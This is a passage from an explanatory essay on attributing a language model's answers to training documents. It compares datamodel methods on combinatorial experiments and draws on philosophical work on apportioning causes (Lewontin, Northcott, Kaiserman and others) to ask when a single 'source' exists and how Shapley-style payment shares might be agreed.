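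Doubling the number of training runs barely helped the linear datamodel, because the shape of its formula limits it. Both product methods did better with 512 subsets than any other method did with 1,024.

The last column is closer to the question about sources. It shows the error in the predicted change in the log-probability of the right answer when all three groups for one relation are removed. The tensor train roughly halved the linear datamodel's error, but its error of 1.4 still puts the probability off by a factor of about four. The method that kept only a few selected terms did by far the worst here, although it predicted random subsets fairly well. Random subsets rarely lack one whole hop while keeping everything else, so good average accuracy on them doesn't guarantee accuracy in this case.

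In a related test with 12 groups, Heidari and colleagues tried to find support sets, which are triples of groups that together supplied all three relations a question needed. They ranked all 220 possible triples by estimated three-way interaction. With 160 new subsets, the tensor train's average precision was 0.76, compared with 0.32 for the method that used all pairs and triples. With 64 or fewer subsets, the tensor train had no advantage.

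### How far the results carry over

The arithmetic task suits the method almost perfectly. Groups that taught the same relation contained identical examples, and the researchers removed the duplicates before training, so the redundancy was as exact as in version II. Real pages differ in wording and reliability. The models also wrote out their intermediate steps, as in the eight-group experiment. The tensor train could choose between two document orders, and one of them helped by already placing groups for the same relation together. Someone investigating a real answer might not know which pages teach the same relation.

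There is one result for facts in a pretrained language model. Heidari and colleagues divided documents that linked sports with music into ten groups and fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on subsets of them 96 times. They measured R², the share of the variation between subsets that a datamodel predicts.

| Datamodel | R² |
|---|---|
| Linear | 0.579 |
| Linear plus the five known sport–music pairs | 0.556 |
| Linear plus all pairs | 0.565 |
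| Sum of products | 0.668 |
| Average of several sums of products | 0.734 |

Adding pair terms didn't help, perhaps because 88 subsets are too few to estimate so many of them. The improvement from products is promising but uncertain, since the 15 test splits reused the same training runs, nearly all with the same seed. Pair terms were enough for the narrower job of finding the strongest pairs, where both methods found four of the expected five.

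On more ordinary data, the advantage mostly depends on the task and the number of runs. For a model fine-tuned to sort news articles, the tensor train was slightly better than other datamodels at estimating Shapley values from 128 subsets, but a method designed only for Shapley values had about a third of the tensor train's error. Over the full range of subset counts, kernels and methods limited to small groups of documents did better than the tensor train.

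Interactions can also change during training, so an estimate of how two documents interact applies to a particular amount of training. In another arithmetic experiment, Heidari and colleagues trained models on each of the 256 subsets of eight groups and checked them every two epochs. Two halves of the same kind of example complemented each other around the time the models learned to use them, but were redundant by the end. Interactions accounted for up to 66% of the variation between subsets at one stage and about 22% at the end.

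### How many combinations would a real corpus have?

The number of possible interactions grows very quickly with the number of documents. The rows below cover the 24-group test, a hypothetical shortlist of 100 pages, the pool of instructions for Llama, and the web corpus of 365 million passages that Chang and colleagues used.

| Documents or groups | Pairs | Triples | Subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 276 | 2,024 | 16.8 million |
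| 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |
| 270,000 | 3.6 × 10¹⁰ | 3.3 × 10¹⁵ | a number with about 81,000 digits |
| 365 million | 6.7 × 10¹⁶ | 8.1 × 10²⁴ | a number with about 110 million digits |

Retraining without each pair of documents in the web corpus would take 6.7 × 10¹⁶ runs, even with only one seed per pair. Gradient methods need far less compute for each estimate, but they don't reduce the number of combinations. Representing joint effects as products reduces the number of values to store, but fitting those products still requires measuring enough subsets. For 24 groups, this took hundreds of training runs.

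We could narrow the search by considering only pages that mention Ana Reyes or Tom Holt, but as with joint removal, we would have to know the bridge already, and we would miss the page about the unnamed goalkeeper. Merging documents into a few dozen groups would also help, but only if no group contains documents for both hops.

Even a short list of pages is hard to explore with random subsets. Suppose we include each page in version III with probability 1/2 and train on 1,024 subsets. On average, only two subsets will lack all nine birthplace pages, and only one of those will include the marriage page. A datamodel fitted to these results would have almost no evidence that the birthplace matters. If we include each page with probability 0.1 instead, about 40 subsets will have the marriage page and no birthplace page. But that probability would not work for a fact with five hops and one page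 for each, because only one subset in 100,000 would contain all five pages.

Testing a specific guess takes much less compute. If we suspect that one set of pages supplies the marriage and another the birthplace, we can train with both sets, with each one alone and with neither. With five seeds for each combination, that is 20 training runs, however many pages each set contains. This is still too much compute for the largest models, but it is practical for a small model or for fine-tuning.

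## When does asking for "the source" stop having an answer?

With unlimited computing power, researchers could train models on every subset of the documents and know v(S) exactly. They still wouldn't have a single number for how much of "Leeds" came from the marriage page, because the rules for dividing credit would still give different numbers. Perhaps only one of the rules is right and nobody has yet shown which, or perhaps there is no correct way to divide a joint effect among the documents.

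### Bricks and mortar

The best-known argument that such shares don't exist comes from genetics. Lewontin (2006), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, first published in 1974, describes two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can measure each man's contribution by counting his bricks. But if one man lays all the bricks and his partner only prepares the mortar, comparing the amounts of the two materials doesn't show how much of the wall each man built. Lewontin concludes that when causes interact to produce a single event, nobody can assign quantities to them. More data wouldn't help, because it makes no sense to say that so many inches of a man's height come from his genes and so many from his environment.

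The two pages in version I supply different things, like mortar and bricks. The nine birthplace pages in version III all supply the same thing, but we can't measure their contributions by counting them, as we could with bricks in a wall, because the answer is already correct after one page.

Lewontin distinguishes this problem from finding out which of two alternative causes was at work. Some patients may have a disorder because of one rare gene, and others because of many common genes and their environment. Research can in principle tell these patients apart. In version IV, we can likewise ask whether the model recalled "Leeds" from page d or composed it from a and b, but asking how much came from a and how much from b is not a choice between alternative causes.

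Scientists often avoid the problem by studying variation instead. In an analysis of variance, they calculate how much of the variation in height across a population goes with differences in genes and how much with differences in environment. Lewontin objects that the result depends on which genes and environments are common in that population.

The same thing happens with documents. Suppose we train models on many subsets of the corpus in version I, including the marriage page 90% of the time and the birthplace page 50% of the time. The birthplace page then accounts for 82% of the variation in the score, the marriage page for 9%, and their interaction for the other 9%. If we swap the two probabilities, the pages' percentages swap too, although the models still combine the same facts in the same way. In version III, the marriage page accounts for 99.6% of the variation if we include every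 page 50% of the time, but only 14% if we include the marriage page 90% of the time and each birthplace page 10% of the time.

Lewontin would rather study the norm of reaction, a table of the outcome for every combination of genes and environment. The outcome function v(S) is the same kind of table. On this view, once we have filled in its 4 rows for version I or 1,024 rows for version III, we know everything about how the pages produce the answer together, and there is no further fact about each page's share of the answer.

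### How much difference, compared with what?

*Apportioning causal responsibility*, a 1988 essay (Sober, 2010), starts with a particle that gravity and electricity both accelerate. We can ask how much each force contributed because the laws of physics let us calculate each force separately. No similar laws let us do this for genes and environment. We can still ask how much difference changing either would have made, but only if we say what we are comparing the change with.

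Northcott (2006) retells one of Sober's examples in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*. Sherlock Holmes shoots Moriarty dead, and Watson would have fired if Holmes had not. Holmes's shot made all the difference compared with nobody firing, but none compared with Watson firing.

For a language model, the alternatives are other corpora that the developer could have used. To describe them, we have to decide what replaces the page, which other documents stay and, if there are several alternative corpora, how much weight to give each one. The leave-one-out score, the Banzhaf value and the Shapley value weight the alternatives differently, so in version II they give a₁ scores of 0, 3/8 and 1/4, respectively. These scores don't contradict one another, because each measures a difference against its own set of alternatives.

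We can't determine from a finished model which set of documents to use, but the decision we need to make sometimes settles it. For example, a developer deciding whether to renew the licence for an encyclopedia can compare the corpus with and without it.

### Can strength be measured for a single answer?

Northcott (2008), in *Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?*, thinks that the critics give up too early. The strength of a cause is

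E(C₁ and W) − E(C₀ and W),

where E is the size of the effect, C₁ is what actually happened, C₀ is the chosen alternative, and W is the background, which stays the same. This works for a single plant. In an invented example, a plant of a genetically modified breed grows to 85 units with expensive fertilizer. It would have reached 55 with average fertilizer, and a plant of the normal breed would have reached 80 with the expensive one. The fertilizer therefore has a strength of 30 and the breed a strength of 5.

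Northcott suggests that people think this can't be done because they imagine a plant with no genes or no environment. Either way there would be no plant, so they would have to credit each cause with the full height.

Version I gives the same result if the alternative to each page is its absence, because both pages have a strength of 1. Less drastic alternatives can give the pages different strengths. Suppose the alternative to b is a page saying only that Tom Holt comes from Yorkshire, and that the model would then guess "Leeds" 30% of the time. Page b now has a strength of 0.7, and a still has 1. If we instead chose a vaguer page about the marriage as the alternative to a, we could just as easily get 0.7 for a and 1 for b. In version III, with absence as the alternative, the marriage page has a strength of 1 and each birthplace page 0, because the formula is then the leave-one-out score.

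Northcott accepts that a cause has no single strength and doesn't see this as a defect. A farmer might have to choose between better fertilizer, which adds 7.5 units to average height, and a better mix of breeds, which adds 2.5. With other options, the fertilizer might add 3 and the breeds 5, so which cause matters more depends on the choice the farmer faces.

This is a convincing defence of asking how much difference a page made, even for one answer from one corpus. But the strengths aren't shares of the answer, because two pages can each have a strength of 1.

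### Contributing to a causing

Kaiserman (2016), in *Cause and Context*, does offer shares that add up to 1. If Alice and Bob join hands around a tree, it makes no sense to say that Alice surrounded the tree more than Bob did. But if she has longer arms, she contributed more to surrounding it. Kaiserman argues that causation works the same way. A group of events either causes an effect or doesn't, but its members can contribute to different degrees, depending on how close each comes to guaranteeing the effect alone. A member's share is

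P(effect, given this cause) / the sum of these probabilities for all the causes in the group.

To use this for pages, we need to know how likely each page was to be in the corpus. Suppose that in version I the probability is 0.1 for the marriage page and 0.9 for the birthplace page. If the marriage page is in the corpus, the model answers correctly with probability 0.9, because it also needs the birthplace page. If the birthplace page is in the corpus, the probability is 0.1. The marriage page's share is therefore 0.9 and the birthplace page's is 0.1. If both pages are equally likely to be in the corpus, each has a share of 1/2.

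In version III, Kaiserman's approach gives nine overlapping causings, one for each support set, and assigns shares separately within each. If every page has a 50% chance of being included, the marriage page's share of each causing is about 2/3 and the birthplace page's is about 1/3. The marriage page's share approaches 9/10 if all the pages are very unlikely to be included, and 1/2 if they are almost certain to be.

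Kaiserman acknowledges that these degrees depend on context, meaning the facts we hold fixed. People discussing a car crash usually have a rough idea of what those facts are, but there is no agreed figure for how likely a page about Tom Holt was to end up in a training corpus. The comparison with arms also fails. We can measure Alice's arms without knowing anything about Bob's, but in version I the "reach" of the marriage page is the probability that the birthplace page is present.

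Braham and van Hees measure degrees of causation by counting the sufficient sets in which a cause is necessary. They agree that the members of a single sufficient set are equally causes. If a proposal needs 51 votes and two voters with 35 and 20 votes pass it, neither voter is more of a cause than the other. Braham and van Hees claim that this count gives degrees of causation a clear and even empirical meaning, because the sets consist of actions that people performed.

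Their two ways of counting agree on version I, but in version III one gives the marriage page half the credit and the other gives it more than 98%. Both counts correctly describe v(S), but we can't tell from v(S) which one measures causal contribution. Braham and van Hees choose between them by asking which gives more reasonable results in examples. That is a sensible way to choose a rule, but people don't usually call it empirical measurement.

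### The case against degrees

Kaiserman quotes a 1988 statement by Richard Wright, whose NESS test is the starting point for these counts, that causation is "not a matter of degree". In Wright's view, something either was a cause or it wasn't. Version I then has two causes and version III has ten, and anyone who wants to pay them different amounts needs a reason other than causation. Law offers several, such as how careless each person was.

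Sartorio (2020), in *More of a Cause?*, calls the appearance that causation comes in degrees an illusion. The problem is that we could measure a cause by how close it comes to being sufficient or by how close it comes to being necessary, and the two measures can conflict. In *Causation Doesn't Come in Degrees*, Sartorio gives the example of a bean dish. Black beans are a large part of the dish, but any other beans would have done. The dish contains only a little cilantro, but no other herb could replace it. Sartorio sees no principled way to decide which ingredient contributed more.

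In version III, the marriage page resembles the cilantro and the birthplace pages resemble the beans. Whether the two measures conflict depends on the probabilities. Suppose the marriage page has a 95% chance of being in the corpus and each birthplace page has a 10% chance. The answer is 95% likely if one birthplace page is known to be present, but only 61% likely if the marriage page is. The birthplace page is therefore closer to sufficient, but only the marriage page is necessary. If every page instead has a 50% chance, the marriage page ranks first on both measures.

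In version I, the two pages tie on both measures if they are equally likely to be present. The measures conflict again if we compare these pages with two pages that each state the whole answer. A page in version I contributes more than one of those pages when measured by necessity, but less when measured by sufficiency.

Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025) argue in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute* that we don't need degrees of causation. Suppose we pay more for the marriage page because it is "more of a cause", and we call it that because it is harder to replace. We could just pay more for it because it is harder to replace.

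They also argue that we can't combine the rival measures into one overall ranking. They rely on Arrow's theorem, a result about voting. It proves that, with three or more items, no method can turn every possible set of separate rankings into one overall ranking and also meet three conditions. If all the separate rankings put x above y, the overall ranking must do so too. The overall order of x and y can't depend on where a third item stands. And no single ranking may always decide the result.

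The argument is weaker for documents than for causes in general. Arrow's theorem applies when we have only rankings, but the leave-one-out score, Banzhaf value and Shapley value all measure the amount a page adds to the score, in the same unit, so we could average them. We would still have to choose the weights, though, and we would disagree about those too.

In *Degrees of Token Causality*, Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg (2026) reply that degrees can be useful without being unique. Nutrition researchers have several competing scores for a healthy diet, but they agree that a poor diet causes disease. People also grade causes in consistent ways. If winning a prize takes both a six on a die and heads on a coin, people rate the six as more of a cause, presumably because it was less likely. If either would have been enough, they rate the more likely event higher. Kaiserman's formula fits the first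 pattern, since it gives the rarer page in version I the larger share.

Illari and colleagues note that scientists often face far too many causes and need to know which to look at first, as does anyone searching a corpus with hundreds of millions of passages. Someone with time to read only one page in version III should read the marriage page, which comes first under every rule for dividing credit we have compared. But Illari and colleagues agree with the critics that degrees of causation can't settle degrees of moral responsibility. Their defence supports using a rough ranking to decide what to investigate, but gives much less support to a publisher's claim to deserve exactly 90% of a payment.

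### Shares by agreement

Publishers and developers could also agree to use the Shapley value because they consider its axioms fair, without claiming that it measures anything. Two business partners can likewise agree to split their profits equally without believing that each of them caused half. The shares would still depend on who counts as a party and how we score the answer, but that isn't a problem if the agreement specifies both.

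Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome*, show how to combine such an agreement with data. They consider a worker who smoked, was exposed to asbestos and developed lung cancer. The risk of lung cancer is 0.12% with neither exposure, 0.95% with smoking alone, 0.67% with asbestos alone and 4.51% with both. They assume that neither exposure ever prevents cancer, and then set the shares by rule:

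- If only one exposure mattered for this worker, it gets all the responsibility.
- If the cancer required both, each gets half.
- If either would have been enough, each also gets half.
- If the cancer would have happened anyway, neither gets any.

Nobody knows which case applies to the worker, so Luo and colleagues average over the possibilities. They assign 51.8% of the responsibility to smoking, 45.6% to asbestos, and 2.7% to other factors. Nobody can tell from the data how many cancers required both exposures and how many required only one, but the unknown number cancels out because the rule divides responsibility equally in both cases. The shares for smoking and asbestos are their Shapley values for the rise in risk, each divided by 4.51%.

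The rule gives each page half in version I, and it is hard to see who would object. In version III, however, the Shapley value gives the marriage page 9/10, and the owners of the birthplace pages might refuse to sign any agreement that uses it. They could propose dividing the money equally between the hops first, so that they receive half between them. If the shares are only a convention, nobody can reject that proposal on the grounds that the marriage page really did cause 90% of the answer.

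A convention can also be easy to apply but unfair. Luo and colleagues mention that online advertisers often give all the credit for a sale to the last advertisement the customer clicked. Under the same rule, the birthplace pages would get all the credit in version III, because they supply the last hop, and the marriage page would get none.

Agreement is probably the best basis for Shapley payments, as long as people settle the rule before they know who will benefit. But someone who defends the payments this way can't also present 9/10 as a discovery about where "Leeds" came from.

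### When the question does have an answer

The outcome function identifies a single document as "the source" if there is exactly one support set and that set contains exactly one document. Suppose page d states the answer and no other pages supply either hop. Then v(S) = d. The leave-one-out score, degree of responsibility, Banzhaf value and Shapley value are all 1 for page d and 0 for every other page, so there is no need to choose between these rules.

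"What are the sources?" requires only that there be exactly one support set. In version I, the answer is a and b.

Credit for an outcome can be divided into shares only if the contributions add up on a stated scale. All the rules for dividing credit then give the same shares. Lewontin's two bricklayers meet this condition if we count bricks, because the total is the number one man laid plus the number the other laid.

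A composed fact can meet it too if we measure log-probability. Suppose the marriage page always multiplies the probability of "Leeds" by nine and the birthplace page always multiplies it by three, so that together they raise it from 0.03 to 0.81. Since log 9 is twice log 3, the marriage page contributes 2/3 of the rise in log-probability and the birthplace page 1/3. These shares don't apply to the rise in plain probability, because the pages' effects on it don't add.

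If we only record whether an answer is right or wrong, no change of scale will let two pages each raise the score by a fixed amount. That would take at least three scores, for neither page, one page and both pages, but a right-or-wrong outcome has only two. So if pages contribute fixed amounts, at most one can matter, which is the earlier condition for a single source.

| Version | Number of support sets | Exactly one support set? | Only one page in it? | Additive? |
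|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1 | Yes | No, two | No |
| II | 4 | No | No, two in each | No |
| III | 9 | No | No, two in each | No |
| IV | 2 | No | Yes for d, no for a and b | No |

Version IV might still have a single source that we can't identify from v(S). If we looked inside the model and found that it had recalled "Leeds" without using the two hops, we could reasonably call d the source. Lewontin thought research could settle this kind of choice between alternatives. Looking inside the model would be less useful in version II, because even if we found where it stores the marriage, both a₁ and a₂ may have helped put it there.

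### Adding the text that teaches composition

The conditions become much harder to meet if we also count the text that taught the model to combine facts. If that text is a single document, version I still has only one support set, now with three members. But if there are 20 worked examples and any ten are enough, version I has 184,756 support sets of 12 documents each, one for every way of choosing ten examples from 20. Even "What are the sources?" then has no single answer. Version III has nine times as many support sets, 1,662,804.

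Real models are unlikely to have such a sharp threshold. If each worked example makes the model slightly more likely to combine facts, a set that is enough for 70% accuracy may not be enough for 75%, so the list of support sets depends on the accuracy we require. Facts that a model infers from many weak hints have the same problem. The models that identified "City 50337" as Paris were trained on 5,045 statements about its distance from other cities. If any half of those had been enough, the number of support sets would have more than 1,500 digits.

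We can avoid this by treating the worked examples as part of the background, as we did at first. Kaiserman notes that a driver's drunkenness contributes a lot to a crash if the only other cause we count is the rain, and less if we also count the design of the tyres and the slope of the road. Leaving out the worked examples is as legitimate as leaving out the tyres and the slope, but we are then asking which pages supplied the facts, given that the model could already combine them.

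That is the right question for a citation, because a reader who wants to check where Tom Holt was born doesn't need worked examples. It is a more questionable basis for payment, since it excludes people whose writing the answer depended on. But the same examples help produce many answers that have nothing to do with Ana Reyes, so it might make more sense to pay for them once than to trace them for every answer.

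### Better questions

Someone who asks for the source usually has a practical purpose, and the purpose often suggests a question that does have an answer.

A reader who wants to check "Leeds" needs only one support set. In version III, we could cite the marriage page and the most reliable birthplace page, even if the model learned more from another birthplace page. A developer who has to make the model forget the answer needs a removal set, and can pick the one that does the least damage to the model's other knowledge.

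An auditor may want to know every way the answer could have arisen, which requires the whole family of support sets. Even a large family can be described briefly. "The marriage page and any one of these nine" describes version III completely, and "any ten of these 20" covers all 184,756 choices of worked examples.

Of these purposes, only payment requires a share for each page. The shares mean nothing until the people involved agree on the rule, the parties and the way of scoring answers.

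| Question | What kind of answer it has | Version I | Version III | Suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which pages would let a reader check the answer? | A set (any one support set) | a and b | a and any one birthplace page | Citing |
| Which combinations of pages would have been enough? | A family of sets (all the support sets) | {a, b} | {a, b₁} to {a, b₉} | Auditing |
| Which pages could we remove to make the model lose the answer? | A family of sets (the removal sets, any one of which will do) | {a} or {b} | {a}, or all nine birthplace pages | Deleting |
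| What would change if this page alone were missing? | A number, with a stated alternative | 1 for each page | 1 for a, 0 for each birthplace page | Auditing, or assessing one deletion request |
| How much should each page earn? | A number for each page, with a stated rule, parties and way of scoring | 1/2 each by Shapley value | 9/10 for a and 1/90 for each birthplace page by Shapley value | Paying |
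| Which one page did the answer come from? | Nothing | None | None | None of these |
| What share did each page cause, whatever rule we use? | Nothing | None | None | None of these |
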